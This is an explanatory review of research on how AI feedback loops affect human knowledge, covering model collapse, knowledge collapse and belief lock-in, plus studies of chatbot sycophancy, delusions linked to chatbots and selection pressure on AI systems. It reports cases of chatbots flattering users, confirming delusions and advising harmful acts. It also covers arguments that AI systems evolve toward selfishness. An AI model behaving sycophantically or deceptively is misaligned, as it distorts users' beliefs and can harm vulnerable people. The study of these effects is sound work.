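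Le studied wrong answers, a separate problem from the loss of rare words, by inventing 2,000 people, assigning each to one of 50 cities, and moving some of them between generations of models. The models trained on text about who lived where. In one version of the experiment, all of this text was current. In another, each new model started from its predecessor's memory, and only 30 percent of its text was current because the predecessor had written the rest.

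| Chance that each person moves between generations | Correct answers, all text current | Correct answers, 30% current | Outdated answers, 30% current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 53% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 53% | 28% | 21% |

Inheriting a predecessor's memory helps if nobody moves, because each model adds new facts to the ones it already has. It does harm if people move often, because the model repeats outdated addresses and nothing in its answer distinguishes them from current ones. When Le started each generation from the original OPT-125m instead, the models gave fewer outdated answers but also fewer correct ones.

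### Are people becoming more alike?

Andrew Peterson extended the worry from models to people and called it *knowledge collapse*. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans." According to *Doom Researching* (2026), language models produce output near the middle of what they learned, people who rely on them mostly see typical ideas, and what those people write becomes training text for the next models. The argument assumes that each round of this cycle moves output closer to the middle and that people rarely look elsewhere. Unusual ideas might survive in libraries, but people may not look for them there because a chatbot is easier to consult.

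Some evidence suggests that writing with AI has this effect. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less well and produced texts that were more alike. They also cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that writing with an AI system affected people's opinions. People who write similar texts may still think differently, but the effect on opinions suggests that the change may go beyond style.

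AI systems can also strengthen biases that people already have. Suppose 55 percent of people label a set of ambiguous pictures "sad." A system that learns from their labels and always gives the likelier one will choose "sad" every time, and people who consult it may lean further that way. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024) in which working with AI amplified people's biases. They caution that much of this evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

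Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell who learned what from whom. If lecturers say "delve" more often after chatbots start to favor the word, they may have picked it up from a chatbot, from colleagues who use one, or from a trend that began earlier. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats machine-written text as a new influence among the many that change language, and argues that researchers need a way to separate its effect from ordinary change. Brinkmann et al. had listed this as an unsolved problem in 2023.

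Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They see this as a sign of the loop, since the newer versions had learned from more recent human text.

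The evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed toward less variety after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant. They don't know what caused the drops. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for, which could change their messages even if their beliefs stayed the same.

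### How feedback could lock in a mistake

Qiu and colleagues use *lock-in* to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. Their formal model shows how this could happen to a false belief even if everyone keeps collecting evidence. In the model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements, tells an AI system their current belief, and gets back a summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI system then summarizes these overconfident beliefs and sends them back to the group.

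The outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of participants, including the AI system, λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the system's belief. If this quantity is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability of arriving there is zero.

With 100 people and one AI system, weights of 0.1 are exactly at the threshold. With weights of 0.11, each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence already in circulation by 1.21. That confidence grows exponentially, and new measurements, which accumulate at a steady rate, cannot keep up. The group becomes certain of whatever the early measurements happened to suggest.

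Qiu and his co-authors consider the threshold easy to reach, which is true only if trust stays the same as the group grows. If the AI system instead divides a fixed amount of trust evenly among its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the formula reduces to λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the system more than they trust themselves. Some people may do so on subjects they know little about. Qiu and his co-authors note that trust tends to shrink as groups get larger, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

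They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing people with different opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority," another copy that had read all their opinions. On every topic, opinions moved toward one extreme and stayed there. But the simulated people never received new evidence, and their willingness to be persuaded may reflect the behavior of language models more than that of Reddit users.

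*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone becomes overconfident. In its model, each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start, then repeatedly averages the opinions of those they listen to with the output of an AI system, which is itself an average of people's opinions. Everyone ends up agreeing, but some people's evidence counts for too much. A developer who knew exactly who listens to whom could correct this by giving certain groups more weight in training. Without that knowledge, no choice of weights reliably improves on having no AI across the range of plausible societies when the system retrains quickly, though some choices do when it retrains more slowly.

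Separate AI systems for particular communities or topics do better in this model, even when they update quickly, because a mistake in one does not automatically spread to the others. The conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that nobody can gather new evidence through experiments or observation. Under that assumption, only the way the original evidence gets mixed affects the outcome.

### Who will still find things out?

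Fresh evidence protects against most of these failures, but somebody has to collect it. In 1988, Alan Rogers explained why people might stop doing so, in the same paper that set out the argument from natural origins. In a changing world, finding something out for yourself gives you current information but takes more effort than copying someone whose information may be out of date. When few people copy, they mostly copy people who have checked, so copiers do better and more people start copying. Eventually copiers are mostly copying other copiers. Copying stops spreading once people do no better by copying than by finding out for themselves. By then, the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*.

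Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulation of this kind. Each of the 1,000 members of the population could copy someone else, learn from the AI system without penalty, or try to find the best behavior alone, which worked about 63 percent of the time. The best behavior had a 1 percent chance of changing at each step. In the long run, the population did no better than one without the system, even when copying people carried a larger penalty relative to learning from the system. This result depends largely on the assumption that the system contains only the population's average knowledge and so adds nothing new.

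Le's version gives the accuracy such a system would reach. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the effort of finding the answer yourself subtracts 0.3. People who do so are always right and end up with 0.7. People who ask the AI system lose nothing to effort, so their average score equals its accuracy. If the system is right more than 70 percent of the time, more people ask it instead of finding things out, and the next model learns from worse text. If it is right less often, people go back to finding answers themselves. Accuracy therefore settles at 70 percent, however much data or computing power the developer uses. If facts have a 5 percent chance of changing with each new model, and copying is otherwise perfect, keeping accuracy at that level requires about 12 percent of the training text to come from people who found things out for themselves.

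In this form of the model, nobody gains from AI in the long run, but two changes to the assumptions improve the outcome considerably. If the effort of finding out varies between people, from 0 to 0.6, the average benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and those who would find learning hardest gain the most. If users can check an answer with an effort of 0.05 and look further only when it is wrong, the average reaches 0.93. Le has tested this part of the argument only in simulations. The second change also requires questions that people can check quickly, for example by opening a cited document, which excludes questions such as how a strict upbringing will affect a child.

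Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar give another reason for people to stop learning, which is that they aren't rewarded for what others learn from them. A doctor needs both general medical knowledge and knowledge of her patient. Working through a difficult case teaches her about the patient and adds a little to general knowledge, but she is rewarded only for helping the patient. If an AI system gives her good advice about the patient, she makes less effort and so adds less to general knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. As it shrinks, facts about her patient become less useful to her, so she makes even less effort.

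Their equation for the stock of general knowledge, X, is:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ)]

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. More accurate AI advice lowers e, while more general knowledge raises it. In the worst case, general knowledge (X) falls to zero and stays there, and even excellent personal advice is useless.

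That can happen only if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. The model sets the cost of effort e at e^α/α, so a lower α means a stronger response, and knowledge can collapse completely only if α is below 1.25. When little knowledge is left, a tenfold drop in X cuts the effort needed to maintain it by a factor of 100. If α is 2, people's actual effort falls only by a factor of about 3, which leaves enough effort for knowledge to recover, but if α is 1.2, it falls by a factor of about 300 and knowledge keeps shrinking. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the general risk seriously but objects that nobody has measured this response.

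It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. In 2023, *Machine culture* already cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than decades of human effort had managed. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do consider AI systems that produce knowledge without people. As long as these systems cannot fully replace human learning, a slump remains possible, but knowledge no longer falls to zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that their model has no overlapping generations, so no older people teach the young what they know. She thinks including them would change the results.

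Acemoglu and his co-authors cite Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as real-world evidence. Activity there has fallen as programmers turned to AI, and people seem to read and write less on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well. Both changes fit the model. But some of the questions people no longer post may have been routine ones that already had answers, in which case the public lost less than the drop in traffic suggests.

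### Can culture speed up and stagnate at once?

Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to make culture change faster. Most of the work on feedback points toward sameness, outdated answers and beliefs that stop changing. Fast change and sameness can go together, because people can all change in the same way at once. If most of a country takes advice from one AI system, an update could change that advice in a day and leave people as alike as before. The simulated Reddit users similarly moved to an extreme together and then stayed there.

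Uniformity still conflicts with selection, because selection needs variety. In Price's formula, the covariance is zero if everybody holds the same belief, so selection cannot change what people believe. A uniform culture can keep changing quickly only if something supplies new variants, and AlphaGo shows that machines can. AI systems could also test thousands of slogans or arguments and publish only the winner. The public would then see little variety, even though much selection had taken place out of sight.

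The studies that predict stagnation mostly leave out the possibility that AI will make discoveries. Le's chains of models and the AI system in Collins's simulation can pass on or lose what people know, but they cannot discover anything. Their results therefore apply reasonably well to AI that recycles human knowledge, but poorly to AI that invents things. The evidence for rapid change is thinner. Its best example comes from a game in which a bad idea loses, so it is little help in predicting how fast beliefs would change where there is no score to show which ideas are better.

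Stagnation and rapid change would damage contact with reality in different ways. In a stagnant culture, beliefs go out of date as the world changes, as when the models kept repeating people's old addresses. People may also have nothing to compare their beliefs with. Everyone else could see the harm the cattle-killing prophecy had done by looking at the Xhosa who refused to follow it. If all parents raise their children on the same advice, they can't learn from families who did something different. In a fast-changing culture, advice may disappear before its results are known, so people never find out whether it was any good. In a culture that was both uniform and fast-changing, whole populations would try one thing after another and learn little from any of them.

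More variety would help with the first problem. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that using a range of different models reduces the narrowing. But *Narrowing the Horizon* is right that sameness is not a problem in itself. It does no harm, for example, when all doctors agree on the correct dose of a drug. Variety can also do harm. Brinkmann and his co-authors warn of a "Tower of Babel" in which personalized AI systems confirm each user's view of the world until people can hardly talk to one another. People in such a society would learn from its variety only if they compared results. Variety would help even less with speed, since people would still have to wait for the results, however many AI systems they consulted.

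## Do conversations with AI systems distort what people believe?

Most of the feedback described so far runs through whole populations over months or years, but a much shorter loop can form within one conversation. Someone mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, the person becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot agrees more strongly. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than give accurate answers. Training on human ratings encourages it because people like to hear that they are right.

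Researchers have looked for distorted beliefs in chat logs, medical records and experiments. An experiment can show that a chatbot changed somebody's mind, but the experiments so far have been short, and researchers can't ethically try to give volunteers delusions. Chat logs and medical records contain serious cases, but researchers can rarely tell from them what the person would have believed without the chatbot.

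### A million and a half conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of chat logs. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations that members of the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI systems read and rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

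The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest, which is home to endangered species, is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. The third kind, action distortion, could occur if she is short of time and lets the system write her public comment, which might not express what she thinks.

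A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations with little relevance to these distortions, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, following written instructions with invented examples. In one severe example, a user says he can predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest his life savings, and the chatbot tells him he may have "a genuine edge." When a rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

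Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of the sampled conversations (about 1,140), and 0.048 percent (about 720) contained signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The table also includes the milder cases, which come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
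|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe, for at least one kind of distortion, in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent each of those about society and culture and those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher figures for the first three topics, at about 9.5, 6.2 and 5.6 percent.

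When Claude distorted reality, it most often did so by agreeing with something the user already believed. The next most common problem was being unjustifiably precise about things nobody could know, and Claude seldom made things up. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some of the severe cases, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" when users said that they were prophets or that intelligence services were stalking them. These conversations usually escalated as the user built on each confirmation, whereas conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level. Users generally asked for what Claude gave them, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

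### Why potential is not the same as harm

Sharma and his colleagues compare the potential for distortion to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so the potential for harm is always there, even though a good doctor does none. Similarly, a conversation rated "severe" may not have distorted the user's beliefs, because the rating is based only on what is in the conversation. The user may have been joking in a way that Opus missed, or may have talked to a sensible friend afterward.

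Even the 0.048 percent is hard to interpret. The researchers think it is probably too low, because people who act on bad advice don't usually come back to tell the chatbot. But some of these users may have already held their beliefs when they arrived, and the study has no comparison group of people who took the same suspicions to a friend or an online forum. It also could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, which matters most for value judgments. Opus found no sign of actual distortion there, but people whose values change over several years are unlikely to say so in a single chat.

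The ratings are also imprecise. When one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases in this test, but such cases are so rare in ordinary use that even a small error rate matters. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent. The first screening step also missed about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would lower the measured rates. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

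### A rise over the year, and a preference for being told

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. Sharma and his colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 of these, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual distortion became more common in the summer, then less common toward the end of the year.

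The cause of the rise is unclear. It began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users brought up more personal subjects over the year, but the rates also increased within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people giving feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may also have changed. If Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, users would have sent fewer complaints about them, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next, so increasing flattery is not an obvious explanation.

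Users gave thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for all three kinds of distortion. The approval rate fell well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a value judgment or an action had actually been distorted. It stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Developers can therefore learn something from ratings about advice that users regret, but little about errors that users never discover.

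This doesn't prove that users prefer distortion, because each rating covers a whole conversation and users may have liked the warmth or the clear instructions. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, rewards such behavior. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches. If the preference model favored disempowering answers, their share should have grown with batch size. The share hardly changed, so this preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behavior much.

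Some answers the test counted as disempowering look fairly harmless. In one conversation, a tired user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me." One answer tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The test classed the first answer as disempowering, and the preference model scored it much higher than the second (0.84 against −0.14), as many people would.

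### Delusions linked to chatbots

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes his case and mentions Allan Brooks, who became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. By the time of the paper, the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases, and press reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

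Doctors have begun to publish cases as well. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. (*Psychosis* is a loss of touch with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and *mania* is a state of extreme energy and elation that can lead to it.) A chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to drugs, so the chatbot may have worsened his condition without starting it.

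The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent would be 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change considerably, and that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these emergencies, since people had psychotic episodes before chatbots existed, and some will write to a chatbot during one.

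In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study with comparison groups. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical center since December 2022, and found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Of these, 28 (0.013 percent of everyone in the search) had notes describing chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

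Of the patients whose chatbot use had made things worse, 61 percent were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the ordinary users and 29 percent of those with delusions about AI. Patients may therefore be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

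These comparisons are all between people with psychosis, so they can't show whether using a chatbot makes psychosis more likely. Clinicians may also ask more questions and write more down when a patient has never been ill before. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy, but far more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues note that in recent simulations, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusional ideas.

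### Who influences whom?

Psychiatrists have long known of *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a person and a chatbot can do something similar. The chatbot adapts to what the user has written, the user takes its reply as outside confirmation, and the user's next message pushes the chatbot further in the same direction. They expect the danger to be greatest for people who tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do, and for lonely people, who may talk to chatbots for longer and have fewer friends to check their ideas with.

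In a simulation meant to demonstrate the loop, one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia about an incident at work, while another copy played a chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is better evidence about GPT-4o-mini than about people, who may be harder to influence.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 390,447 real messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An AI system marked 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data far better than one in which only users influenced chatbots.

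A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect halved in less than half a turn. A chatbot's delusional message had an initially weaker effect on the user, but this took about 0.8 turns to halve and was the larger effect after about two turns. Chatbots' messages affected their own later messages for longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. In these logs, users tended to start delusional passages, which chatbots then tended to keep going.

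The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's, which doesn't show that one causes the other. A sleepless night, for example, could make a user both write something strange and stick to it the next day. All 19 people had suffered delusions, so the study can't show how often similar exchanges leave someone unharmed.

### How four confirmations can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot's agreement can persuade a reasonable person of something false. A man thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his coworkers are plotting to get him fired. He describes his day to a chatbot, which replies "confirmed." He assumes it would say this 90 percent of the time if there were a plot and 30 percent of the time if there were not, so he treats the reply as three times as likely if there is a plot. But the chatbot is sycophantic and would say it 80 percent of the time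 even without a plot, so the reply is actually only 1.125 times as likely if there is one.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, each confirmation multiplies the odds by this ratio. A chance of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After four confirmations, the man's odds are 0.25 × 3⁴ = 20.25, a probability of 95 percent. The correct odds are 0.25 × 1.125⁴ ≈ 0.40, a probability of 29 percent.

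| Confirmations | What the man believes | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 22% |
| 2 | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 87% | 26% |
| 4 | 95% | 29% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong about how often the chatbot agrees with people. He has little chance to learn this because he doesn't see its conversations with anyone else. Even 29 percent is too high if the four answers are not independent. If the chatbot just sticks to its first answer, as chatbots tend to do, judging from the logs, the other three give him no more evidence and he should stay at 22 percent.

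Chandra and colleagues built a fuller model in which the chatbot reacts to the user. In the model, vaccines are safe, but a simulated user starts out undecided about this. In each round she states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever answer best supports what she has just said, even if that means inventing evidence. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 percent sure that vaccines were unsafe.

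This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, and even a chatbot that was sycophantic only a tenth of the time produced a measurably higher rate than the impartial one. Chandra and his co-authors cite an estimate that real models are sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time.

They then tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot from inventing anything. Spirals became less common but didn't stop, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. For example, it could tell a user who feared vaccines about a child's real allergic reaction and leave out a large study that found no danger. The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that they could estimate how sycophantic it was during the conversation. This worked better, especially against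 very sycophantic chatbots, which were easier to detect. Some risk remained even when the researchers combined the two remedies, because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

That remaining risk must be small. A user who starts at 50 percent and reasons correctly about a source she understands will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thought possible. With a billion people talking to chatbots, that rate would still affect a great many of them. Real users also reason less well than this. Both Torres and Brooks came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, and both carried on. But real users have relatives, newspapers and doctors, which the model leaves out.

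### What happens in controlled trials

Several experiments have compared more and less sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives. On the rating scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more certain that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices a chatbot to help them solve problems, and the less sycophantic version corrected more of their mistaken beliefs.

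Neither result shows that talking to a chatbot is worse than not talking to one, because a critical chatbot may improve people's judgment by more than a flattering one harms it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. Participants had to discover a hidden rule, and the chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to finding it, much as evidence chosen to confirm their guesses would have.

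The broadest trial, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), had more reassuring results. In it, 1,500 people each chose between actions in ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

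The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but did not leave people detectably further apart than those who had no chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

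Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In the example of the suspicious man, this would mean using a ratio near 1.125 instead of 3. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than the others, which fits that explanation. The participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, unlike the people who had discussed their quarrels.

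The trials may have differed because of the information available to the chatbot. It can give someone asking about an investment facts and calculations that they lacked. But if someone asks who was to blame for a quarrel, it has only that person's account, so it can do little except agree or express doubt. This would also explain why distortions in the Claude conversations were most often about another person's thoughts. The trial of 30 tasks included no questions of that kind and no conversations that went on for weeks, so it is weak evidence about delusions.

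### A vulnerable minority or a whole population?

Delusions can ruin lives without changing a society's beliefs much. As an invented example, suppose everyone in a country gives a false idea a 20 percent chance of being true. If chatbots fully convince one person in 2,000, the country's average confidence rises by 0.04 percentage points. If they instead move everyone from 20 to 25 percent, the average rises by 5 points, or 125 times as much. This larger shift would not put any extra patients in hospital, and Opus would probably not rate any of the conversations as severe.

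Sycophancy strengthens whatever the user already thinks, so it pushes different people in different directions. In the simulations by Chandra and his colleagues, some users became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. Across a country, that would produce more disagreement, and many of the errors would cancel out in the average. A whole population would drift only if something pushed most people the same way, such as a slant that many conversations share. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated AI system affected people's own opinions, comes closer to showing this than the studies of delusions do.

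The people around a deluded person can usually tell that something is wrong. Torres's beliefs were alarming because hardly anyone shared them. A belief that cuts someone off from his family does him great harm, but it has few ways to spread. But relatives and doctors can't provide the same check on a belief they have also picked up from chatbots.

The reassuring trial offers less reassurance on this point, because participants with opposite leanings moved closer together. They weren't pushed to extremes, but they did become more alike. In tasks with a correct answer, they also became more accurate. But their choices converged about as much in tasks that depended on personal values and had no correct answer, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger. The trial measured only immediate decisions. To find out whether this convergence lasts and spreads, researchers would have to follow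 chatbot users and non-users for years, while there are still enough non-users to study.

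## Are AI systems selected for pleasing people rather than informing them?

If chatbots pushed most people in the same direction, the cause would have to be something many chatbots share. Different companies build them, but those companies all train models on ratings, test several versions before releasing one, and compete for users, who can adjust a chatbot's manner to suit themselves. At each step, people keep some versions and drop others. If they keep choosing pleasant versions over accurate ones, chatbots will become more pleasing and less informative, whether or not anyone wants that.

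### Can AI systems evolve?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems much as it acts on animals. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ from one another, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more copies than others. These conditions don't require genes, and web browsers meet them. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with new websites, and Microsoft turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

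AI systems meet the conditions too. Companies offer many different models, build new ones with methods and data that worked before, and imitate their competitors' successes. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a trait must covary with the number of copies, as in Price's formula, and must also help cause the differences in that number. The causal requirement matters because a chatbot that flatters its users might have won most of them by arriving early, in which case its success wouldn't show that flattery helps chatbots spread.

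Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. People could lose touch with reality under a much weaker assumption, which is that AI systems spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. Hendrycks points out that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so they end up rewarding false statements that match their own mistakes. He also predicts that people will grow attached to charming AI systems and be outraged at suggestions to destroy them.

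The conditions show that some selection takes place, but not how strong it is or what it favors. Hendrycks acknowledges that they leave its strength open, writing that they make the risk "a question of degree."

### Breeders and their customers

Critics can object that AI development is more like dog breeding than natural selection, because developers choose the traits they want. Hendrycks replies that developers choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection." Dog breeding supports him to some extent. Breeders of flat-faced dogs plan every litter, yet many of the dogs struggle to breathe because breeders select for the look buyers want.

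The reply is strongest where customers can't see the harm or don't mind it. It doesn't show that developers have no choice, since they sometimes give up a trait that users like. Hendrycks also accepts that selection would be weak if AI systems changed slowly, differed little and faced little competition. Only a few companies make the most popular chatbots, but they compete hard and replace their models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the much newer GPT-5.1 a month later, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

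In a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, the philosopher Brendan Kelters considers what happens when customers lose their influence. He argues that selection favors norms that benefit people only among those who depend on people or are related to them. AI systems have little kinship with humans, and they will depend on humans less as they take over more roles. Such norms should therefore weaken, both in AI systems and in institutions that AI dominates, whatever progress researchers make on alignment. Kelters calls this process *systematic alignment decay*. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* adds that people can also secure good treatment through threats, but that threats require power too. Kelters concludes that a tolerable future requires people to curtail AI.

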